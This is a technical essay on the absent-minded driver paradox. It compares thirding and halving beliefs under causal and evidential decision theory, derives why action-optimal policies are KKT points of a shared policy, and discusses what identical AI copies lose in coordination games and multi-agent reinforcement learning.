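*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) defends the thirder's odds with a bet. A passenger rides in a car that is equally likely to exit or continue at each of two intersections, which he can't tell apart. At the start, and again at each intersection, a seller offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start he thinks the probability of this is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5 and refuses. At an intersection he thinks it is 1/3, so he expects to gain $3.33 and buys, even though he knew from the start that he would reach an intersection.

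Aumann and colleagues check the purchase against whole journeys. Half the time the car leaves at the first exit and he has wasted $30. A quarter of the time it leaves at the second exit and he has wasted $60. In the remaining quarter he holds two winning tickets and is $140 ahead. Buying at every intersection therefore earns him $5 per journey on average, and the break-even price is $33.33, the same price a thirder would give. His probability of winning changed without any news because being at the start is like knowing he is at the first intersection, where the ticket is a bad buy, whereas when he is at an intersection, it might be the second, where the ticket is a good buy.

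The argument works only if he can buy twice. If the seller honoured only one ticket per journey and refunded any other, the fair price would be $25, which corresponds to the halver's odds. The break-even price of such a bet depends on how often it pays as well as how likely the event is.

### Which belief goes with which decision theory

To choose an action, a copy needs beliefs about its position and a view of what its choice brings about. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the second. Under causal decision theory, a copy evaluates an action by its effects, holding the other copies' choices fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it evaluates an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken it. A copy that exits with probability 1/3 has good evidence that its twin does too, so under evidential decision theory it considers what happens if both do.

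Piccione and Rubinstein's original calculation lies between the two: the present choice carries over to later intersections but not to earlier ones. Combining each of these views with each rule for beliefs gives six answers to the driver's problem. The table shows the p at which each combination settles, followed by the average payoff per trip.

| Choices that change with the present one | Thirding | Halving |
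|---|---|---|
| None (causal) | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Later ones only | 4/9, worth 1.19 | 1/2, worth 1.25 |
| All (evidential) | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

The best plan passes the test for only two combinations of decision theory and belief: causal decision theory with thirding, and evidential decision theory with halving. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it passes both tests in every single-player game with imperfect recall. They cite Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), among others, for how each belief came to be matched with a decision theory.

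The evidential thirder goes wrong by counting twice. In the nine trips at p = 2/3, the driver collects 4 twice and 1 four times, a total of 12, or 4/3 per trip. An evidential thirder credits every arrival with the payoff of the whole trip. The six longer trips have two arrivals each, so their payoffs go in twice, and the total becomes 24 over fifteen arrivals, or 1.6. For a general p the average is

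(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which peaks at √(7/3) − 1, about 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* derived this formula and identified the error: a trip through both intersections involves two decisions but pays only once. Exiting more often raises the average per arrival partly by reducing the number of arrivals, which is of no use to a driver who wants a good average per trip.

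A causal thirder also counts arrivals, but credits each one only with the difference that the action there makes. The gain per arrival is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). A trip has 1 + p arrivals on average, so the gain per trip is 4 − 6p, with nothing counted twice. The evidential halver avoids double counting by counting each trip once and letting both choices change together, which gives a payoff of 4p − 3p².

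Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet to argue against halving, and it shows the same pattern. On each waking, Sleeping Beauty can accept a bet that wins her x dollars if she wakes only once and loses her $1 if she wakes twice. If she always accepts, she wins x half the time and loses $2 half the time, so she should accept only if x is more than 2. A causal halver compares x/2 with 1/2 and accepts if x is more than 1. At Piccione and Rubinstein's figure of x = 1.1, she loses an average of 45 cents per experiment. An evidential halver knows that if she accepts now, she accepts on both wakings, so she compares x/2 with 1 and gets the right threshold. A causal thirder also gets it right, because she compares x/3 with 2/3. An evidential thirder compares x/3 with 4/3, so she turns down good bets where x is between 2 and 4. Piccione and Rubinstein's bet therefore counts against halving only when halving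 is combined with causal decision theory.

Schwarz concludes from the driver's problem that one had better be a halver. This follows if evidential theory is right, but a causal thirder reaches 2/3 too. Schwarz objects to the values the causal thirder assigns. In the bar, deciding by a fair coin is worth 5/4 to the driver, but at an intersection the causal thirder's formula values it at 3/2 or more, whatever he believes about his other choice. Someone might exploit the difference by trading coins with him. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern had noticed something similar. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 as soon as he reaches an exit, so he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop. These higher figures are averages per arrival. They rank the actions correctly at p = 2/3 but should not be used as prices for the trip.

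An agent can lose by treating the expected values he calculates at an intersection as prices. Suppose someone at each intersection offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip there. The best plan is to accept, since the driver can expect at most 4/3 without the offer. But a causal thirder who has planned to refuse and drive on with p = 2/3 will refuse, because at an intersection he expects 1.6 from driving on. If he had planned to accept, he would keep that plan too, because continuing would at best bring him to the same offer again. He therefore sticks with whichever of the two plans he already has, even if it is the worse one. An evidential halver compares 4/3 from refusing everywhere with 1.5 from accepting everywhere, and accepts.

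Evidential theory with halving is therefore the stricter test. Tewolde and colleagues show that, in general, any policy that passes it also passes causal theory with thirding, but not the other way round. The evidential test still isn't strict enough to single out the best plan, because it assumes that choices change together only within one information set. In Battigalli's example, the watcher and the partner have different information sets. No run enters any set twice, so the two tests coincide, and the pair that averages 3.5 passes both.

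The evidential test also takes more work. A copy can check a policy causally by comparing the available actions one at a time, but to check it evidentially, it has to compare every way of randomizing among them. If the driver considered only "always exit" and "always continue", he would choose to continue and end up at the motel, even though randomizing does better.

Which theory suits a copy better depends partly on what could really happen. Exact copies with the same observation won't adopt different probabilities, so the agent might have been unable to plan the causal test's unilateral deviation in advance, as Tewolde and colleagues note. But a copy on one machine has no influence over the other machine, and a causal theorist will see no reason to evaluate its choice as if it did. The choice of theory doesn't change the answer in the driver's problem, provided each side pairs its theory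 with the right beliefs, but it can change the answer with the offer of 1.5.

### Simply following the plan

In Wei Dai's proposal, the driver remembers or recomputes at each intersection the plan that was best at the start and carries it out, without having to consider which intersection this is. Dai wrote for a community that had been developing updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best at the outset and doesn't revise it based on where it finds itself. In this problem, choosing a policy that way is the same as planning in the bar.

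*The Absent-Minded Driver* compares this with action-optimality, which is more complicated. Several policies can qualify as action-optimal even though only one of them is the best plan, and none qualifies if the driver has no coin. Dai wonders why Aumann and colleagues didn't just recommend sticking to the plan. Dai's guesses include that this answer was too simple to publish and that it ignores the probability of being at the first intersection, which seems as if it should matter. One commenter argued that it can't matter, because the probability depends on how the driver decides, so he has to decide before he can calculate it.

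Piccione and Rubinstein agree with part of this. They call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although their puzzle is about a driver who re-examines the plan. One half of their paradox is the principle that an agent needn't re-examine a plan when neither its information nor its tastes have changed.

Dai's advice to follow the best policy is hard to improve on when the programmer has already found that policy. The copies then have nothing to work out when they act, and they need no theory of beliefs. If nobody has done the planning, each copy must find the global optimum itself. If several policies are equally good, the copies must all pick the same one. Copies with identical code can do this, but copies whose code is only similar may not. And if a copy is running a policy that may not be the best, the advice doesn't help it judge that policy. The local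 tests are useful here because a copy can apply them to whatever policy it is running.

All of this assumes that the agent's confusion is symmetrical, meaning that if a copy at the second position thinks it may be at the first, a copy at the first thinks it may be at the second. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops that assumption and constructs a case where the best plan is not action-optimal. Its driver, a kind Piccione and Rubinstein had already mentioned, would recognise the first intersection if he were there but, at the second, isn't sure which one he has reached. A copy that failed to infer from its own uncertainty that it must be at the second position would be in a similar state, and the guarantee that the best plan survives reconsideration might not hold for it.

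### Experiments with people

When Huck and Müller had people play Gilboa's game, those who kept changing partners came close to the driver's best plan. Those who stayed with one partner learned to divide the roles, with one always exiting and the other always continuing, according to *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006). Deck and Sarangi also point out a weakness of using pairs. Many people care about what a partner earns or like to leave the partner a decision to make, and such people will exit less often than a lone driver would.

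Deck and Sarangi tried to make individual subjects forget in their own experiment. Students in busy places such as the student union received a handheld computer that showed a new road map every five seconds, with payoffs at the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. In the same five seconds, they also had to match a letter for ten cents. Each of fifteen maps appeared twice, and a subject's first choice counted for the first exit and the second choice for the second exit. Subjects then took a memory test in which they tried to pick out the maps they had seen from a set of sixteen. Deck and Sarangi report that subjects did become absentminded, and that a substantial number behaved as the paradox predicts, exiting on the road when they would have planned to continue.

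The comparison with planning was uneven, however, because subjects had to plan one action, "exit" or "stay", for both exits, but on the road they could vary their choice from one appearance of a map to the next. *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) shows why this matters with an example that pays 1 for the first exit, 5 for the second and 2 for passing both. Without randomizing, the best plan is always to continue, for a payoff of 2. With randomizing, it is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 7/3. A subject could therefore exit more often on the road than in the plan and still be consistent.

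In both stages, Levati and colleagues had subjects randomize with an imaginary urn of 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". Subjects chose the mixture and the computer drew the balls. In the planning stage, they filled one urn for each of 56 maps (14 sets of payoffs, each in four background colours), and the computer drew from that urn at both intersections. In the action stage, each of these maps came up twice, mixed with others over 144 rounds, and subjects filled an urn every time, with no time limit. In two of the four versions of this stage, they also had to guess which intersection they were at.

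Subjects made a second choice for every map, even if they had exited on the first, so they always passed through the information set exactly twice. If they reset both choices, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's approach, the probability of continuing still falls, by an amount equal to the subject's probability of being at a second intersection where the choice still counts. With the original driver's payoffs, the probability of continuing falls from 2/3 to 1/3, as it does in the original problem. By Aumann and colleagues' reasoning, it need not fall at all.

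Subjects put more "exit" balls in the urn on the road than they had when planning, in all four versions and for ten different sets of payoffs. This is better evidence than Deck and Sarangi's that people change their minds in the direction of the paradox, although the planning stage always came first and practice may have played some part. Indifference doesn't explain the shift, because a subject who expected to follow the best plan at the other intersection would neither gain nor lose by exiting more often at this one, and indifferent people have no reason to lean the same way. Perhaps many subjects thought, as the driver does, that this might be the exit that leads home.

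## Why action-optimal choices are stationary points of the shared policy

The driver's gain from continuing, (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), is the slope of his payoff curve divided by 1 + p, the average number of intersections he reaches per trip. Similarly, in any single-agent decision tree, the slope of the payoff with respect to an action's probability equals the information set's visit frequency times the action's causal value.

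The causal value of an action is the agent's expected payoff if it takes that action on this visit and follows its policy on every other visit, given thirding beliefs about which node it has reached. A copy that compares causal values considers only its own next action, but because of the identity, it also learns whether a small change to the shared policy would help the whole team.

### Deriving the identity

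Let x be the probability that the policy gives to action a at some information set. The average payoff is the sum, over all complete runs, of each run's probability times its payoff. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of all the choices in it, including those made by chance, so x appears as a factor once for each time the agent takes a at that information set.

Now raise x by a small amount δ and leave every other probability alone. If a run takes a twice, its factor x² becomes

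(x + δ)² = x² + 2xδ + δ².

The term 2xδ has two equal parts, one for each visit that can contribute the extra δ while the other contributes x. The term δ², in which both visits contribute δ, is negligible next to the others when δ is small, so it does not affect the slope. Runs with more visits work the same way. The slope has one part for each visit on which the run takes a, with that visit's factor x replaced by 1.

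Next, collect the parts that belong to one node h. The factors before h multiply to P(h), the probability that a run reaches h. The factors after h are those of an agent that has just taken a and then goes back to its policy. Added up over all the ways the run can end, these parts give P(h) × V(h, a), where V(h, a) is the average payoff from taking a at h and following the policy from there on. The slope is the sum over all nodes h in the information set:

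Σ P(h) × V(h, a).

The visit frequency F is the sum of P(h) over the same nodes, so the slope is also

F × Σ (P(h)/F) × V(h, a).

Here P(h)/F is the thirder's probability of being at h, and V(h, a) is the value at h when only the present action is changed to a. The sum is therefore the causal value of a. If no run reaches the information set, every P(h) is zero and so is the slope.

Tewolde and colleagues prove the identity in this way and trace the idea to Piccione and Rubinstein and to a working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. The derivation requires no assumptions about what the agent believes. The thirding weights appear because each node contributes to the slope in proportion to how often runs reach it. A causal halver uses different weights, so he settles at p = 0.74 in the driver's problem, where the payoff curve is already falling.

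We can check the identity on the driver, who continues with probability c and exits with probability e at each intersection. His expected payoff is 4ce + c², with slope 4e + 2c in c and slope 4c in e. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both slopes are 8/3. Piccione and Rubinstein calculated that either action is then worth 8/5 to him at an intersection. He reaches 5/3 intersections per trip on average, and 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3, which matches the slopes.

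Raising c lowers e by the same amount, so the driver's expected payoff changes with c at a rate equal to the difference between the two slopes, 4e − 2c = 4 − 6p.

The identity gives the exact slope, which only approximates the effect of a finite change in p. At p = 1/2, continuing is worth 2, exiting is worth 4/3, and he reaches 1.5 intersections per trip on average, so the slope is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. At that slope, raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 would add 0.01 to his payoff, but it adds 0.0097, from 1.25 to 1.2597. The 0.0003 shortfall comes from trips on which the change affects both of his choices.

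A small change in p is an evidential change, since it applies at every visit. The identity shows that the causal method, which changes one visit at a time, gives its main effect. The two methods can give different results for large changes. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues define the value of a causal deviation, as judged from the start of the game, by extending the payoff curve in a straight line from the current policy, and they warn that the results can be unreasonable far from that policy. The driver who always continues gets a payoff of 1, and the slope there is −2. A straight line back to p = 0 gives always exiting a value of 3, although the actual payoff is 0. The line adds a loss of 1 from exiting at the first intersection to a gain of 3 from exiting only at the second, but no trip can include both exits.

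### Copies that act at the same moment

If n copies with the same observation all choose at once, the visit frequency is n under every policy. The slope of the team's expected payoff in the probability of an action is then n times the expected payoff when one copy takes that action and the other n − 1 follow the policy.

Let w be the probability that each of the two taxis drives to work, and h the probability that it drives home. The taxis earn 1 if they make the same trip and 2 if they split up, so their expected payoff is w² + h² + 4wh, with slope 2w + 4h in w. If one taxi drives to work, the team earns 1 if the other does the same and 2 if the other drives home, for an average of w + 2h, which is half the slope.

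One can also picture a separate dial on each copy. Turning all n dials slightly has n separate effects, one per dial, plus much smaller effects from runs in which several dials matter at once. The slope is n times the average of the separate effects, which are all equal if the copies are interchangeable. A copy that doesn't know its own position should consider this average.

The agents' incentives can be opposite even when they average to zero. Suppose agent A always takes the first intersection and agent B the second, and they continue with probabilities a and b. Their payoff is 4a − 3ab. At a = b = 2/3, its derivative is 2 with respect to a and −2 with respect to b. The shared policy is stationary only because these derivatives cancel.

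The visit frequency need not equal the number of copies. Emmons and colleagues describe two robots that arrive at a resource only one of them can use. The resource is worth 6 to the team if the robot that gets it has a high need and 4 if that robot has a low need. Each robot is equally likely to have either need and knows only its own. If both act cautiously, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, that one gets it. If both act aggressively, they destroy it.

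The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with some probability x when need is high. The average payoff is 5 + x/2 − 3x²/2, so the slope is 1/2 − 3x. The visit frequency of the "high need" information set is 1, because there are two robots and each has a high need half the time. A robot in that position can expect the team to earn 6 − 3x if it is aggressive and 5.5 if it is cautious. The difference is 1/2 − 3x, as the identity requires. It is zero at x = 1/6, where the team earns about 5.04 on average. (Emmons and colleagues give 4.28, because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

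### Stationary points

A policy is a stationary point if no small permitted change raises the payoff to first order. A permitted change moves some probability from an action the policy uses to another action at the same information set. This raises the payoff if the second action has the higher slope. So at a stationary point, all the actions the policy uses at an information set have the same slope, and no unused action there has a higher one.

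These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum when the variables have limits, as probabilities do.

If F is not zero at an information set, then by the identity, dividing the slopes there by F gives the causal values. The KKT conditions then require that every action in use has the same causal value and that no unused action has a higher one, which is what it means for a policy to be action-optimal. If F is zero, all the slopes are zero, so the KKT conditions hold automatically, and the causal test does not apply because the policy never reaches that information set. The argument works in both directions, which proves the main theorem of Tewolde and colleagues, that a policy is a causal equilibrium (it passes the causal test at every information set it reaches) if and only if it is a KKT point of the payoff.

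The slope doesn't have to be zero when a probability is already 0 or 1. At x = 1/6, a robot with a low need can expect the team to earn 4.58 if it is cautious and 3.67 if it is aggressive. The team would gain if low-need robots were aggressive less often, but their probability of being aggressive is already 0.

Because the slope includes the visit frequency, it can be small even where a copy is making a large mistake. Suppose a copy gets an unusual observation in one run out of a thousand and could gain 1 by acting differently. The slope for that change is only 0.001, so a designer who stops improving the policy once all slopes are nearly zero may never correct the mistake. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues argue that it is right to measure errors from the start of the game for AI agents and teams, because such agents should care about how an error affects the average payoff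 of the whole run. A person who cares about their situation at the moment of acting might measure errors differently.

A mistake in a situation that never arises does not affect the slopes, so a bad policy can pass the causal test even if the agent forgets nothing. Suppose an agent with perfect memory chooses left or right twice. It earns 1 for left both times, 2 for right both times, and nothing if the choices differ. Its policy is to go left first, then left again whatever it did first. If it considers going right first, it expects to go left afterwards and earn nothing, so it doesn't change. Its plan to go left after a first right is a mistake, but the causal test does not cover that plan because the agent never goes right first.

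### Why a local optimum is an equilibrium

A local optimum of the shared policy is a policy that no nearby shared policy beats. It must be stationary, because otherwise some small change would raise the payoff. It is therefore action-optimal. If the copies are interchangeable and each acts once per run, no copy can gain by deviating alone, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium.

This is the first main theorem of Emmons and colleagues. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner pointed out in 1972 that the best possible plan for a team is an equilibrium, because a member who could gain by changing strategy alone would raise everyone's payoff above the maximum. The new result is more useful in practice because a large team may be unable to find the best plan, and many training methods search for local optima.

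A test of nearby policies can rule out gains from large deviations by a single copy, because the team's payoff is linear in that copy's probabilities when the other copies are fixed. If a small step in some direction doesn't help, a larger step in that direction doesn't either.

Emmons and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction, without using slopes. They suppose that the shared policy is a local optimum but that one copy could gain by switching to action a. They then change the shared policy slightly, so that each copy plays a with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the old policy. With ten copies and ε = 0.001, this change affects no copy in about 99% of runs, exactly one copy in about 0.99%, and two or more in about 0.0045%.

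When exactly one copy switches, the team gains on average, because this is the profitable deviation that the argument started from, and the copies are interchangeable. When two or more switch, the team may lose heavily, but such runs are about 220 times rarer than runs with one switch. If the losses still outweigh the gain, a smaller ε makes multiple switches even rarer relative to single ones. For example, if a single switch gains 0.01 and a multiple switch loses 100, the new shared policy is still better when ε is below roughly one in 45,000. So the old policy was not a local optimum, because there was a better policy right next to it.

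The theorem is easy to check on another example from Emmons and colleagues. Four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each beside a group of guests, and each holds either food or drink. Guests can reach every robot except the one at the opposite corner. A group adds 2 to the total payoff if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can get no drink. Each robot is out of reach of exactly one group, so any two robots can swap places without changing the total payoff.

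If each robot holds drink with probability d, the total payoff is

4 × [2 − 2(1 − d)³ − d³],

and its slope is 12 × [2(1 − d)² − d²]. A single robot serves three groups. For each of them, holding drink rather than food gains 2 if the other two robots within reach both have food, and loses 1 if they both have drink. The robot's own gain is therefore 3 × [2(1 − d)² − d²], a quarter of the slope. Both are zero at d = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, where the total payoff is 6.63.

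Both proofs require only that no small shared change helps to first order, so every stationary point is an equilibrium, not just every local optimum. Conversely, if no copy can gain by deviating alone, every action the policy uses has the highest causal value, so the policy is stationary. For interchangeable copies that act once per run, the stationary points are therefore exactly the shared policies that form a Nash equilibrium.

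A copy that acts several times in one run may gain by changing two of its actions together, which the causal test does not cover. For example, the agent that always goes left could earn 2 by going right both times. Emmons and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a complete plan as a single action and letting each copy choose at random among plans. Always going left is no longer stationary, because giving the plan "right both times" a small probability raises the payoff.

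The result also holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. If each copy's payoff is always within ε of the common payoff, a copy that alone deviates from the local optimum can gain at most 2ε. If the team's policy is only close to a local optimum, the most a copy can gain by deviating alone is proportional to the distance from that optimum.

Emmons and colleagues apply the theorem to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward. Developers often train one policy for all the agents. If training reaches a local optimum, the theorem implies that at least two agents have to change before the common payoff can rise, so training one agent further while the others stay fixed cannot help. But the theorem applies to a local optimum in the probabilities of actions. A neural network may get stuck at parameter values that no small adjustment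 improves, even though a small change in the probabilities would help. The proof also requires that an agent can shift a tiny amount of probability to one particular action, which is impossible if, for example, it must draw its actions from a bell curve.

### Equilibria at the bottom of the curve

The theorem does not work in reverse, because an equilibrium among copies need not be a local optimum of their shared policy. A small game shows this. Two copies each choose A or B. They earn 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the shared policy chooses B with probability q, the average payoff is

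(1 − q)² + 2q² = 1 − 2q + 3q².

The slope is 6q − 2. For a single copy, choosing B is worth 2q and choosing A is worth 1 − q, so it gains 3q − 1 by choosing B instead of A, which is half the slope.

This curve has three stationary points. At q = 1 both copies always choose B and earn 2, which is the global optimum. At q = 0 both always choose A and earn 1, which is a local optimum because the slope there is −2 and q can't go below zero. At q = 1/3 the slope is zero and the payoff is 2/3, the lowest on the curve.

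All three policies are Nash equilibria. At q = 1/3, a copy whose twin follows the policy expects 2/3 from either A or B, so it has no reason to change. But if both copies change q by δ in either direction, their payoff rises by 3δ². This gain comes entirely from runs in which both copies' changes matter, and a copy that considers only its own deviation leaves those runs out.

In the taxi example, the coin toss is the best shared policy when the team wants the taxis to split up. Emmons and colleagues also consider a version in which each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis. The team then earns 1 if the taxis make the same trip and 0 otherwise. The coin toss is still an equilibrium, but it is now the worst shared policy.

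A stationary policy can earn the lowest possible payoff. On the three-intersection road, the driver gets 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, so if he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p). If he always exits, he earns nothing. Continuing just once doesn't help, because he would exit at the next intersection. Always exiting therefore passes the causal test, although he could earn 0.75 on average by tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

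The driver chased by a policeman in Lambert and colleagues' game is in a similar position. In their equilibrium, she continues with probability 0.62 and he waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. Her payoff against him is 0.38, while always continuing would give her 0.45 and always exiting 0.55. Her policy is the worst possible one against his, but the pair of policies is still an equilibrium in Lambert and colleagues' sense because no single change helps her.

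All-A is a different kind of bad equilibrium, because even changes that both copies make together don't help unless they are large enough. Raising the reward for both choosing B doesn't change this. If it is 100 instead of 2, the payoff is (1 − q)² + 100q², and the slope at q = 0 is still −2. The payoff falls until q is about 0.01 and is back above 1 once q passes about 0.02. Two copies that always choose A would therefore miss a reward of 100, even though a policy only about two percentage points away is better than theirs.

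### From the best plan to the causal test

With halving beliefs, the evidential test rules out all-A. A copy that takes its own choice as evidence of its twin's compares all values of q along the curve and picks q = 1. A policy is an evidential equilibrium if it passes the evidential test at every information set. In general, every planning-optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium.

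At an information set, an evidential halver weights the payoff of each run that enters the set by the run's probability, adds the results, and divides by R, the probability that a run enters the set. Her choice there can't change R, because a run first enters the set before any choice is made there, and it can't change the runs that never enter the set. She therefore ranks her options as she would by the average payoff of the whole game. A policy is an evidential equilibrium if, at each information set, its action probabilities give the highest possible average payoff when those at the other sets are held fixed.

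A planning-optimal policy gives the highest payoff overall, so no change at a single information set can improve on it. If a policy's probabilities at each information set are the best possible given those at the other sets, they satisfy the KKT conditions for that set. These conditions compare actions only within a set, so the policy as a whole is a KKT point and hence a causal equilibrium.

A single agent always has at least one policy of each type, because the payoff is continuous and reaches a maximum. The same order holds with opponents, but an evidential equilibrium may not exist, as in the game between the driver and the policeman. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game does have a causal equilibrium.

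If there is only one information set, choosing the best policy at each set means choosing the best policy overall, so the evidential equilibria are exactly the globally optimal policies. The original driver, the two taxis without district information and the A/B game each have only one information set.

With several information sets, the evidential test considers them only one at a time. Suppose the two copies in the A/B game can read their own serial numbers, and the shared policy gives separate instructions for numbers 1 and 2. All-A would fail the test without serial numbers, but it now passes because changing the instruction for one number while the other copy keeps choosing A earns nothing. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues use a tree with these payoffs to show that such equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan, since the reward for both choosing B can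 be as large as one likes.

An evidential equilibrium may not even be a local optimum. When the taxis always start in different districts, their payoff is 1 + r + s − 2rs, where r and s are the probabilities of driving to work from the residential and the business district. At r = s = 1/2 they earn 1.5. Changing either probability alone doesn't change the payoff, so this policy is an evidential equilibrium. But it is a saddle point, because the payoff rises if r increases and s decreases by the same small amount, and falls if both increase by that amount.

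Tewolde and colleagues give an example with three actions that separates all three types of policy. At the first information set, the agent chooses L, C or R. After L it has to choose there again, and it doesn't remember having chosen before. At the second information set it chooses X or Y. It earns 5 if it takes L, then R, then X, and it earns 1 if it takes R straight away and then Y. Everything else pays nothing. Using each letter for the probability of that action, the payoff is

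5 × L × R × X + R × Y.

The policy "always C, then X" earns 0. It is a causal equilibrium, because the agent would have to depart from C twice to earn the payoff of 5, once to take L and once to take R. It fails the evidential test, because choosing L and R with equal probability at every visit would earn 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/4. It isn't a local optimum either, because moving a small probability ε from C to an even mix of L and R earns 5ε²/4.

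This bad equilibrium depends on the agent's plan to choose X. If a fair coin picked X or Y instead, R would earn 1/2 on average by itself, so the agent would have a reason to leave C. At the only stationary point, the agent would then choose R with probability 0.6 and L with probability 0.4, earning 0.9 on average. (Tewolde and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round.) R and L both have slope 1.5 there, while C, which the policy doesn't use, has slope 0.

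In the original version, the policy "always R, then Y" earns 1 and is an evidential equilibrium. If the agent plans to choose Y, moving any probability away from R lowers the payoff, and if it always chooses R, X earns nothing. Small changes at both information sets together also lower the payoff, so the policy is also a local optimum. The best plan is to mix L and R equally and then choose X, which earns 5/4. To reach it from "always R, then Y", the agent has to make large changes at both information sets at once.

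## What copies lose by being unable to differ

The two taxis earn 1.5 on average by tossing fair coins, and they would earn 2 if their owner could send each on a different trip. Being unable to differ therefore lowers their average earnings by 0.5.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in the XOR game, where two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Its payoffs are those of the taxi game minus 1, so a shared policy can earn at most 0.5 on average, however long it trains. Agents with separate policies can learn to earn 1, and which agent takes which action depends largely on where their training starts.

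The drivers lose more by having to share a policy. In Gilboa's game, the best shared policy earns 4/3 on average, while two agents that may differ earn 2 on average if one always continues and the other always exits. An agent that could tell the intersections apart would earn 4 every time. Giving the agents serial numbers unrelated to their positions would therefore raise the team's average payoff by 2/3, and numbering the exits would raise it by 8/3.

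In larger teams the loss can be very large. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example with an even number n of agents and two actions. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1. The best shared policy chooses each action with equal probability and earns 2/2ⁿ on average, or 1/512 for ten agents. The loss is this large because only two of the 1,024 combinations earn the reward. If any five-five split earned it, ten copies using this policy would succeed about a quarter of the time.

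### One copy out of ten

Suppose an alarm reaches n copies of a program and exactly one of them must restart a server. The team fails if no copy acts or if several do. If each copy acts with probability p, the probability of success is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Its slope is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²(1 − np), which is zero at p = 1/n. Each copy should therefore act with probability 1/n, and the team then succeeds with probability

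(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

When exactly one of several identical copies must act and each randomizes independently, their best chance of success is 0.5 for two copies, 0.44 for three and 0.39 for ten, and it never falls below 1/e, about 0.37. With ten copies, nobody acts in 35% of runs and two or more act in 26%. Copies with separate policies would succeed every time, because the programmer could choose which one acts.

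The loss levels off here because the team needs only one copy to act differently from the rest. If n copies instead have to do n different tasks, the best shared policy is for each copy to pick a task uniformly at random, which succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ. That is 0.22 for three copies, 0.04 for five and less than 0.0004 for ten.

Always choosing a earns the ten robots 1 for certain. With separate policies, they could always collect the larger prize of 1 + ε, which requires exactly one b and nine c's. By the one-of-n calculation, a shared policy produces that combination at most 39% of the time. Mixing the two plans is worse than the better of them, because all the robots have to follow the same plan in the same run to earn either prize. The robots should therefore always choose a unless the larger prize exceeds about 2.6. For small ε, they lose only ε by being unable to differ.

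Copies can lose less if they can divide their effort. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies agents that each split one unit of effort among several tasks, and compares the best payoff when all agents split it the same way with the best payoff when they may specialise. Suppose there are two agents and two tasks, each task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. Specialists earn 1. Identical agents earn 1/2 if they give half their effort to each task, and the same on average if each tosses a coin to choose one task for all its effort. With three agents and three tasks, dividing the effort equally earns 1/3, while choosing at random earns about 0.22 on average.

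If a task's score is instead the average effort, specialists have no advantage. More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that specialising never helps if evening out the agents' efforts on a task never lowers its score. They also prove that it does help if concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents always raises the score, unless the best plan in which all agents act identically puts all effort into one task.

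### Small changes in different directions

At the best shared policy, neither taxi can gain by changing alone, but the two gain if they change in opposite directions. If Auto drives to work with probability 1/2 + δ and Mobile with probability 1/2 − δ, they earn

1.5 + 2δ².

If both taxis use probability 1/2 + δ, they earn 1.5 − 2δ². The coin toss is a maximum when the taxis must share a policy, but only a saddle point when their policies may differ. The same is true of the best shared policy for Gilboa's two drivers, who earn 4/3 + 3δ² if one continues with probability 2/3 + δ and the other with probability 2/3 − δ. This may be why Huck and Müller's subjects drifted into separate roles when they kept the same partner.

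Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a locally optimal shared policy remains locally optimal when copies may change in different ways if and only if the policy is deterministic.

A game is degenerate if it has a degenerate equilibrium. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two players could each switch to another action, while the others keep theirs, without lowering the payoff. An equilibrium in which players randomize is degenerate if the payoff is the same for every combination of actions the players might draw.

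To see why deterministic optima are stable, suppose two copies each deviate from such a policy with probability 0.001. They may gain a lot when both deviate in the same run, but that happens only once in a million runs. Each copy is the only one to deviate in about one run in a thousand, and because the game is non-degenerate, at least one of them lowers the payoff by doing so. If the probability of deviating is small enough, these losses outweigh the gain. This is why the ten robots' policy of always choosing a is stable, even though a very different arrangement would do better.

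If the policy randomizes, a copy can switch among the actions it already uses without changing the payoff, as long as the others don't change. But some group of copies can change the payoff by choosing particular actions together, since otherwise the randomizing would make no difference. For the smallest such group, some combination of actions pays more than the average. If each member chooses its part in that combination slightly more often, the average payoff rises in runs where all the members' changes take effect and stays the same in other runs. For the taxis, the smallest group is the pair, and a combination that pays more is "Auto to work, Mobile home".

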